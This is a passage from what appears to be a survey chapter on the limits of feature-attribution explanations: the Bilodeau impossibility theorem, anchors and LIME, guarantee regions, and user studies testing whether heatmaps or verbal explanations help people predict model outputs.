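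They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution for one input and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when feature j changes by up to δ. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly accepts the null hypothesis, and sensitivity, here in its statistical meaning, is the probability that the user correctly rejects it. Each is the lowest such probability over all models that fit the corresponding description.

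The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For every such method and every way of deciding from its scores,

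specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit.

Two models with a single feature x can have the same attribution at an input even though their outputs change in opposite directions near it. Model A is f = x. Model B is f = 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and f = 2 − x above that. Both models output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness forces the attribution at x = 1 to be 1 for both. But near x = 1, the output of A rises with x and the output of B falls. A user who sees an attribution of 1 and answers "rising" with probability p, and "falling" otherwise, is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p.

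Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour. They fix a model's behaviour near the input, then add a straight piece farther away and adjust its slope until the attribution takes any value they choose. The same construction can also give completely different attributions to models that behave identically near the input.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the interval of interest, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include the required piecewise linear functions, which sufficiently large ReLU networks can represent. The theorem fails for linear models because most attribution methods correctly recover a linear model's behaviour.

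A gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes, the gradient can perfectly distinguish a feature that hardly affects the output from one that clearly does. Their proof uses the definition of a derivative, so how small the changes must be depends on the model. The gradient does not give this limit, just as the 0.71 was missing at the start of this section.

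The theorem does not cover deep Taylor decomposition, because deep Taylor scores add up to the output itself, without subtracting the output at a baseline, and can depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. But deep Taylor can fail in the same way. For x between 0 and 2, Model B is the network f = max(0, 1.5a − 2.5b), with a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.8). At x = 1, the z⁺ rule passes the entire output of 1 to a and from there to x. Deep Taylor also gives x a score of 1 in Model A, even though the two models have opposite slopes there. This single counterexample is not a general theorem, but it shows that a positive deep Taylor score does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output.

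The result describes the worst case over all models in the class. Training may produce only some of these functions, and a user who knew which ones could do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by considering averages. For simple polynomials with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter but less than half of the models. The attribution's sign is therefore informative on average for these polynomials, but wrong too often to rely on.

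The theorem also partly restates the difference between decomposition and sensitivity, but the study of cancer trials shows that users read decompositions as if they described the effect of changing a feature.

### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether attributions do better on trained networks. They used five tabular datasets about wine, credit, chess, proteins and shellfish. They also used three image datasets, which contained handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

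One task was to predict from the attribution whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it. This matters for algorithmic recourse, such as when a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. The other task was to predict whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, which helps to find spurious features such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but often they did not beat guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing, including the plain gradient. The theorem's exception for gradients is therefore of little practical help with images, probably because a 10% change is not small for an image network.

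For images, the tests covered ten single pixels per picture. Few users want to know what one pixel does, so the results give little evidence about whether a heatmap locates the object that matters. The tests also ran integrated gradients with only 20 steps, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a baseline of zeros generally performed worse than one of minimum values, but both were often close to guessing.

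Their alternative is to skip the attribution and query the model directly. To distinguish a feature with no effect from one that changes the output by at least ε within a distance δ, a user can evaluate the model at n random points in that range. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, this finds a real effect with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never reports a false one. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations already give 92%. But the number grows exponentially when several features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90%.

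### From LIME to anchor rules

LIME also runs the model on many points around the input, but summarises the outputs as an attribution. It first represents the input as components that people understand, such as the words of a sentence. It then runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores.

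Unlike a gradient, LIME describes changes of a size that the user chooses. If it used Gaussian noise with σ = 1 around (2, 1), without extra weights or a penalty on large coefficients, its coefficients would equal the average gradient, (1.58, −0.67), which is also SmoothGrad's result. But the coefficients do not show where LIME's linear formula fits well or badly.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows how an explanation of one input can mislead readers about others, using a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive score. A reader might conclude that "not" makes other sentences positive too, but it has the opposite effect in a sentence with "not good".

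Anchors replace the linear formula with an if-then rule that states its own scope. For the same sentence, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the model predicts "positive". An anchor A for an input x must hold for x and have a high precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues define over altered inputs z:

precision(A) = P(z has the same label as x, given that A holds for z)

coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

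They require a precision of at least 95% and prefer the rule with the highest coverage among those that meet this requirement. Precision here means the precision of the rule, not human precision, and is the same as what Dasgupta and colleagues call sufficiency.

In the two-unit network, suppose both features range evenly from 0 to 3 and the answer is again "yes" for scores of at least 2.5. One anchor for (2, 1) is "x₁ is at least 1.75 and x₂ is at most 1". The lowest score under this rule is 2 × 1.75 − 1 = 2.5, so its precision is 100%, and it covers 14% of all inputs. A person can tell at once whether the rule applies to any other input with features between 0 and 3, but unlike the gradient, the rule does not show how the score changes with x₂.

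Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the search builds rules step by step:

1. It starts with an empty rule that applies to every input.
2. It extends each current rule by one condition that the explained input meets.
3. It estimates the precision of the new rules by running the model on altered inputs that satisfy them, and spends most of these runs on rules that are hard to tell apart.
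4. It keeps the ten most precise rules and repeats the process.

Whenever a rule meets the precision requirement with high statistical confidence, the search compares its coverage with that of the best rule so far. It ends when no extension can improve on that coverage. The search took between a few seconds and a few minutes for the examples in the 2018 paper. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier.

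A short anchor can expose a fault that an attribution would leave unclear. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that answers questions about pictures. For one picture, the anchor for the answer "banana" was the single word "What". The model gave this answer to about 95% of the generated questions that contained the word, including "What is the ground made of?". An attribution with a high score for "What" would have highlighted the word without showing that it was enough to determine the answer.

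### Anchors and LIME with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much it helps to state which inputs an explanation covers. They used simulated users, which are programs that predict a model's labels by applying an explanation mechanically. They trained a logistic regression, a boosted ensemble of 400 trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets, which covered income, whether former prisoners were arrested again, and loans.

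One simulated user applied each LIME formula to every test input and predicted correctly in 65.7% to 81.0% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. Another used anchors, made predictions only where an anchor's rule applied, and was right in 93.4% to 99.7% of those cases.

A person with a LIME explanation might sensibly predict only when the formula gives a clear answer. A third simulated user did this. Ribeiro and colleagues adjusted its threshold on the test data until the user's precision matched that of the anchors. The table shows the results for the neural networks.

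| Data | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME everywhere | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

At equal precision, neither anchors nor LIME consistently covers more inputs. The main advantage of anchors is that they specify which inputs they cover, whereas a LIME user would have to guess the threshold. The right thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed greatly between models trained on the same data, so a rule of thumb would not work.

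Anchors have high precision because the search selects for it, but this leaves them with low coverage. An average anchor for the re-arrest network applied to about one case in ninety. The simulated users also cannot misread a rule or lose patience, so Ribeiro and colleagues ran a separate study with people. The comparison included neither gradients nor deep Taylor maps, although three of the models were neural networks.

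### Boxes around a linear explanation

Anchors state a scope by giving up the linear formula. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, keep the formula and add a box that specifies a lower and an upper limit for every feature. Inside the box, the simple formula g must agree with the model f to within a chosen tolerance:

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

They require this for at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence.

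For the two-unit network, g is 2x₁ − x₂. If both features range from 0 to 3, the largest box around (2, 1) in which g is exact has x₁ from 1.5 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1.5. This box covers a quarter of all inputs, half as many as the linear region, because its sides are parallel to the axes and the region's border, x₂ = x₁, is diagonal. But the box's four limits are easy to read, and the gradient's predictions are correct inside it.

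Finding the largest box is hard with many features. Havasi and colleagues prove that the number of model evaluations needed, even for an approximate search, can grow like the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways for 10 features, about 155 million for 30, and more than 10^200 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

Their algorithm therefore looks for a large box rather than the largest one. It begins with a range for each feature alone, then combines the features gradually, using the earlier ranges to limit the search. To check a candidate box, it samples random points inside and rejects the box if the formula fails at any of them. If the formula failed on more than 1% of a box, 459 random points would all pass less than 1% of the time. Because the algorithm tests many boxes, each test is stricter than this.

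On five datasets with 4 to 30 features, the method found much larger boxes than simpler searches did. With linear formulas, it averaged about 16,000 model evaluations for 4 features and 245,000 for 30. In artificial data with ten features, the box contained 53% of the cluster of points around the explained input, compared with 14% for a greedily grown box and 0.5% for a sphere.

The boxes can also expose a misleading explanation. Havasi and colleagues built linear formulas that gave no weight to an important feature, and compared a model that ignored this feature with one that used it. The box was much narrower along that feature for the model that used it. This difference could help detect the manipulated models described in the previous section.

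The guarantee applies to the box's volume, but real inputs are not spread evenly through the box. If most of them fall in the 1% where the formula fails, the explanation is wrong for most real inputs in the box. Havasi and colleagues tested linear formulas and small decision trees fitted to random samples. They did not test gradients, but the definition allows the gradient's own linear formula as g.

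A deep Taylor map is harder to fit into this scheme because it does not define a formula g for other inputs, so we have to decide what it predicts for them before we can determine where it is valid. At (2, 1), the z⁺ scores are (3, 0). We could read them as 1.5 points for each unit of x₁ and nothing for x₂. This reading predicts 3 at (2, 2), where the score is 2, and 4.5 at (3, 1), where the score is 5. Both points are in the linear region or on its border, so the gradient predicts both scores correctly.

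### Regions that also exclude

An anchor shows where a prediction holds, but the same prediction may be just as common elsewhere. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region A of inputs and a range B of outputs that belong together in both directions. Inputs inside A should produce outputs in B, and inputs outside A should not. They score a pair by multiplying two probabilities:

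P(output in B, for inputs in A) × P(output not in B, for inputs outside A)

In the two-unit network, let B be all scores of at least 2.5. Every input in the earlier anchor, where x₁ is at least 1.75 and x₂ is at most 1, has a score in B. But 25% of the inputs outside the anchor do too, so its value is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The region 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2.5 fits this network better because its border is slanted, while an anchor's sides are parallel to the axes. Every input in this region also has a score in B, but only 3% of the inputs outside it do, so its value is 0.97.

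Chen and colleagues therefore describe regions by quadratic formulas, which allow slanted lines, ellipses and similar shapes. They adjust the region and the output range together by gradient descent, and also learn which features they can leave out. On four datasets covering credit risk, loan defaults, mushrooms and fraudulent websites, the regions scored between 0.75 and 0.99 on new data, better than all 17 other methods in the comparison.

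The lowest value was for credit risk, where inputs inside the region gave the specified output 88% of the time and inputs outside it gave a different output 86% of the time. Part of the advantage comes from the choice of measure, because Chen and colleagues optimised their regions for it and most of the other methods were designed for other purposes.

These regions summarise a type of behaviour, such as confident positive predictions, instead of explaining one chosen input. They are harder to apply by hand than a rule. A quadratic formula in 20 features can have up to 231 coefficients, and one in 784 pixels can have more than 300,000. Leaving out features reduces these numbers, but Chen and colleagues tested only tabular data and artificial data with two features.

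### What a stated scope costs

Near a decision boundary, almost any change alters the prediction, so an anchor has to fix nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose predicted probability of a high income was 57%. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age group and occupation, so it applied to very few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, although users may still generalise it wrongly.

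Requiring higher precision still narrows the rule for inputs away from the boundary. Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchors for another person in the same income dataset. When they required a precision of 50%, the rule applied to 7,438 test records, and 95% of them had the same label. When they required 95%, the rule applied to only 1,690 records, and 98% of them had the same label.

Every such figure also depends on which inputs the method samples. Suppose we shorten the anchor for the two-unit network to "x₁ is at least 1.75". This rule is always right if x₂ never exceeds 1, but it is right only 75% of the time if x₂ is spread evenly from 0 to 3. Dasgupta and colleagues give a similar example of an animal recognition system whose explanations can safely leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

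They also split the income data into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group, at 0.93, and SHAP in the other, at 0.89. A user who applies a model to a new population therefore has to check the explanations again. Anchors can also conflict when two rules with different predictions apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest warning the user and raising the required precision.

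Some researchers avoid sampling by proving that no exception exists. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within a given radius. At (2, 1), if each feature may change by 0.3, the score can fall to 2 × 1.7 − 1.3 = 2.1, which is low enough for the answer to change to "no". If x₁ is fixed at 2, the lowest score is 2.7, so fixing x₁ is enough to guarantee the prediction. Fixing only x₂ is not enough, because the score can still fall to 2.4.

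For general neural networks, finding the smallest such set is even harder than proving that a single set is sufficient, which is intractable in the worst case. Refaeli and colleagues therefore use networks that add up separate functions of a few features each. They prove that the problem is just as hard for these networks unless the groups of features hardly overlap or the guarantee takes a stricter form.

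The method was tested on nine tabular datasets. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, an average explanation contained 20% of the features and took 40 seconds to compute. On a dataset about home loans, it took about 12 minutes. The features outside an explanation could change only within a radius of 0.1, so the proofs that the prediction stays the same do not cover inputs that differ more. On breast cancer data, the average explanation contained 1.6% of the features, so many explanations must have been empty, which means that no change within the radius could alter the prediction.

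### Rules for photographs

None of these scopes works well for single pixels. Even if the search were feasible, a person would learn almost nothing about another photograph from a rule such as "pixel 3,071 is brighter than 0.4", because the same pixel shows something else in that photograph.

In a 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues divide a photograph into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and look for an anchor, a set of patches that preserves the prediction when another image replaces the rest. For a photograph that a network had classified as a zebra, the anchor left out the animal's head and some of its legs, but the network still classified about 95% of the altered images as zebras. With the anchor for a beagle in place, the network still recognised the dog underwater or with a human body.

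These anchors reveal surprising things about the network, but they apply only to altered copies of one photograph. The patches have the shape and position of parts of that picture, so nobody can check whether the rule holds for a different photograph of a zebra. The altered copies also look nothing like real photographs, so a precision of 95% on them may not carry over to pictures the network normally receives. In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that image explanations of this kind cannot be compared between pictures.

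## Testing what people can predict after seeing explanations

A rule or a box can specify where an explanation holds, but people may still use the explanation incorrectly. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which participants study some of a model's predictions and then predict its output for new inputs. A participant's answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong.

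### How a forward-simulation test works

In the training phase, participants see several inputs and the model's outputs. One group also sees an explanation of each output, while a control group does not. In the test phase, both groups predict the outputs for new inputs, and the difference between their scores measures how much the explanations helped.

The result can depend on whether the test inputs come with explanations. Suppose a method coloured every image red if the network's answer was "boat" and blue if it was "car". Participants who saw these colours during the test could predict every answer without learning anything about the network. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore show participants explanations only during training. Another solution is to keep explanations in the test but ensure they do not reveal the network's answer.

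Colin and colleagues add a second control group, which sees saliency maps computed from the image alone, without the network. If any colourful map made people look more carefully, this group would improve too. Each person takes part in only one group, because someone who has already done the task without explanations would probably do better the second time anyway.

Participants can also score well by relying on their own knowledge. If a network classifies nearly all animals correctly, a person can predict its answers by naming the animals. A common remedy is to include many of the network's mistakes in the test.

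Most tests require an answer for every input, which mixes up human precision and perceived coverage. Suppose the two-unit network answers "yes" for scores of at least 2.5, and a participant has seen only its gradient at (2, 1). A participant who confidently applies that gradient to the input (2, 5) will wrongly answer "no" and lose precision, while one who answers "I don't know" loses only coverage. A test without that option can't distinguish people who know the limits of an explanation from people who misapply it.

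### Anchors and LIME with real users

Ribeiro and colleagues let 26 students, all with some training in machine learning, answer "I don't know" when they compared anchors with LIME. They asked the students to make a prediction only if they were very confident.

Two of the tasks used the income and re-arrest datasets. Each student browsed 10 predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's answers for 10 new people. They made 10 more predictions after seeing one explanation and another 10 after seeing a second. Everyone had LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. In the remaining tasks, a neural network answered questions about two pictures, and the students predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. LIME explanations had at most five terms and anchors had one to five conditions, so they were similar in length.

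Each cell in the table gives human precision, perceived coverage and the average number of seconds per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income | Re-arrest | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8%, 79.6%, 29.8 s | 83.1%, 63.5%, 35.7 s | 61.5%, 39.8%, 18.7 s | 68.4%, 30.8%, 13.9 s |
| One LIME | 68.3%, 89.2%, 28.5 s | 98.1%, 55.4%, 24.6 s | 57.5%, 71.5%, 8.6 s | 76.3%, 54.2%, 11.1 s |
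| One anchor | 100%, 43.1%, 13.0 s | 97.8%, 24.6%, 14.4 s | 93.0%, 31.9%, 5.4 s | 98.9%, 27.3%, 3.7 s |
| Two LIME | 89.9%, 78.5%, 37.8 s | 72.9%, 63.1%, 24.4 s | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two anchors | 87.4%, 62.3%, 10.5 s | 95.8%, 45.4%, 19.2 s | Not tested | Not tested |

On the income data, students with one LIME explanation made confident predictions for 89.2% of people, and 68.3% of those predictions were right. For every 100 people, they made roughly 61 correct predictions and 28 confident mistakes. With one anchor, they made about 43 correct predictions and no mistakes. Whether LIME's extra correct predictions are an advantage depends on how harmful the mistakes are.

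For the first picture, students' precision fell from 61.5% with no explanation to 57.5% with LIME, while their perceived coverage rose from 39.8% to 71.5%. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned about this kind of human error in 2016.

Anchors were not more precise in every comparison. One LIME explanation did as well as one anchor on the re-arrest data, and two LIME explanations did slightly better than two anchors on the income data. The individual percentages are also uncertain because the study had so few students and only 10 predictions per round on the tabular data.

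The results for effort are more consistent, since students predicted faster with anchors in every comparison. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. Seeing one LIME explanation saved almost no time on the income data. Part of the time saved in the other tasks may have come from practice, because the round without explanations always came first.

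The study did not test gradients or deep Taylor maps. Like them, LIME scores each feature, but a list of five terms is much easier to read than a heatmap with thousands of pixels.

### Predicting an image model from heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with 64 people who had a technical background. The participants predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar training images with the classifier's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these 12 images, computed with the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself.

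Participants who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounted to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The classifier labeled 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The maps did not change how confident the participants were.

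Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in only 42.9%. Many of them probably judged by what they themselves could see in the photograph.

The maps did affect what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the classifier used, parts and shapes that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, made up 83.9% of the features with maps and 54.6% without. Participants with maps mentioned background and colour less often. This could be a disadvantage if the classifier misses a horse because the picture is too dark, since a heatmap can't show a property of the whole image. The maps for missed animals also usually highlighted very little, so they gave few clues about what had gone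 wrong.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, found that heatmaps did not significantly help people predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about pictures. Each of the 280 online workers saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 50 training images and 50 test images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The explanations were Grad-CAM maps, the model's own attention maps, or a chart of its confidence in its top five answers. None made a significant difference, whether workers saw them in both phases, only in training or only in the test.

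Simple feedback helped much more. When workers learned after each training guess how the model had actually done, their accuracy rose from 62.7% to 75.8% for predicting correctness and from 21.3% to 51.1% for predicting the exact answer. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have given 31.4% accuracy on exact answers, so the workers had learned more than which answers were common. They noticed, for example, that the model was bad at detailed counting and based its counts of people on the general layout of the scene.

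The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 73.1% accuracy when given the question and the map, but only 65% when given the question and ordinary image features. The workers apparently could not use this information. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

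### Recognising the model's mistakes

In a related kind of test, participants see the model's output and judge whether it is correct. This is closer to how people use a classifier in practice, but it doesn't measure whether they can predict the model's output.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with an image classifier's predicted label and its confidence. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction. The researchers had altered some of the photographs to fool the classifier.

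| Shown with the label | Everyday categories (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and object map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday categories, seeing similar images helped people more than any heatmap did. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and similar images both made people significantly worse at spotting mistakes. Heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong, so they gave people little reason to reject a wrong label.

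Heatmaps did better on unaltered everyday photographs. After weighting the cases by how often they occur in practice, Nguyen and colleagues found that accepting labels above the best confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But the object map, which marks the most conspicuous object and uses no information from the classifier, also improved on the threshold by at least 6 points. The benefit may therefore come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from explaining the prediction.

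Nguyen and colleagues had also planned to test the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but dropped both after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) describes a similar problem in a model that answers questions about pictures. People judging whether the model could answer correctly were right 57.2% of the time without attention maps and 56.9% with them. The maps misled people when the model attended to the relevant part of the picture but still gave a wrong answer.

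### Tasks where the location is enough

Heatmaps were more useful in two of the three tasks that Colin and colleagues tested. Each participant saw five images with the network's predictions and one kind of map, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. They repeated this twice with new images and could look back at the examples with maps during the tests.

In the first task, a network used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a network had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. Half of the husky, wolf and fox images were ones the network had misclassified, so recognising the animal did not help.

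The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests for each group of about 30 people.

| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient×input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
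| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures the effect on the output. On the husky task, only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map on the leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

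Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps help when knowing where to look is enough to discover the rule. Someone who sees the snow highlighted can guess that the network relies on snow. But if a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their length, shape or colour matters. Consistent with this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three tasks differed in many other ways. The researchers had also deliberately created the bias in the husky test, which made it easier to study than a fault nobody suspects.

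Maps that did best in a deletion test did not help people more, and some of the least useful maps had the best scores. But maps from different methods also differ in sharpness and complexity. To find out whether faithfulness itself matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping the maps' appearance the same.

### How correct an explanation has to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 200 participants could use explanations to predict the output of a simulated classifier. The researchers knew the classifier's exact rule. Participants saw a wavy curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether the classifier would assign it to class A or class B. Each curve contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B, placed at random and covering 15% of the curve's length. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so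 the relevant one was hard to find without the heatmap.

The heatmap showed where the relevant part of the curve was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so Baer and colleagues could display it during the test without giving away the answer. Because the curves were abstract, participants also could not rely on familiar objects, as they can with photographs.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to heatmaps that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. In the 70% group, for example, they shifted the highlighted area so that 70% of it covered the relevant part and 30% covered the stretch next to it. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike in all four groups. Participants made 20 training predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

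| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average test accuracy | Named the right pattern | Described only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 9 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% correctness and 16.5 points lower at 55%. The difference between the 70% and 55% groups was 1.9 points, and the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval ranging from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

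Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. The pattern also fits a steady decline that stops once people are guessing. The drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar in size, and by 70% people's accuracy was already close to that of guessing.

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test predictions right, while many others stayed near 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Incorrect heatmaps seem to reduce the number of people who work out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. One likely reason is that a shifted heatmap covers part of a slope as well as the peak or valley, which makes the relevant shape harder to recognise.

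Even a perfect heatmap was not enough for more than half of the participants, who still had to discover the rule themselves. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas and did not mention the curve. They may not have understood how to use the heatmap.

Some participants predicted well but described the wrong rule. Of the 23 who scored at least 80% with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks or valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to describe it. Others may have relied on a habit that worked for these curves but might fail on different ones. A high score in forward simulation therefore doesn't prove that someone knows why the model makes its decisions. Conversely, of the 17 people in the 85% group who named the right pattern, 9 scored below 80%.

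Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group and 59% in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly hardly at all otherwise. These results support Leavitt and Morcos's warning that a striking picture can make people feel they understand something even if the picture is inaccurate. They also weaken studies that only ask people to rate maps, such as Bhusal and colleagues' comparison of adversarially trained networks.

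The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the less correct heatmaps misled people or were just useless. Its measure of correctness is also hard to apply to real networks, because nobody knows which region is relevant. A deletion score does not show whether a gradient map of a photograph corresponds to 85% or 55% correctness.

### Attributions put into words

For language models, researchers can turn an attribution into a sentence that names the most influential part of the text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether such sentences make a model easier to predict. Three open language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, in place of a human participant, saw a passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer another question about the same passage. It made these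 predictions with and without an explanation of the first answer.

The table gives the range across the three models for how much each explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation of the first answer | Increase |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
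| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Sentences helped much more than single words, probably because a word means little without its context. Naming the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Explanations that a language model had rewritten to be more fluent lost most of the benefit.

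The step-by-step reasoning was the most useful, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. The Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The reasoning probably helped GPT-5-mini understand both the passage and the model.

The results may not carry over to people, who read more slowly than GPT-5-mini and may overlook details. Hong and Roth obtained their attributions by altering parts of the text and measuring the effect on the answer, so they did not test gradients or relevance propagation.

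An earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), did include human participants. They predicted a model's yes-or-no answers to variations of a question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations made both people and language-model judges more accurate. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge but only 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without help. The model wrote these explanations as text, so the result does not show that people would benefit from attributions put into words.

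### Precision and effort for gradient and deep Taylor maps

The studies with people give only limited support for the first half of Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 remark, that gradient and deep Taylor explanations can have high precision and low effort. The plain gradient raised accuracy from 75.2% to 84.8% on the leaves but did not help significantly with the huskies or the foxes. In the cat and horse study, the LRP maps produced a small gain, but participants were still wrong about two times in five.

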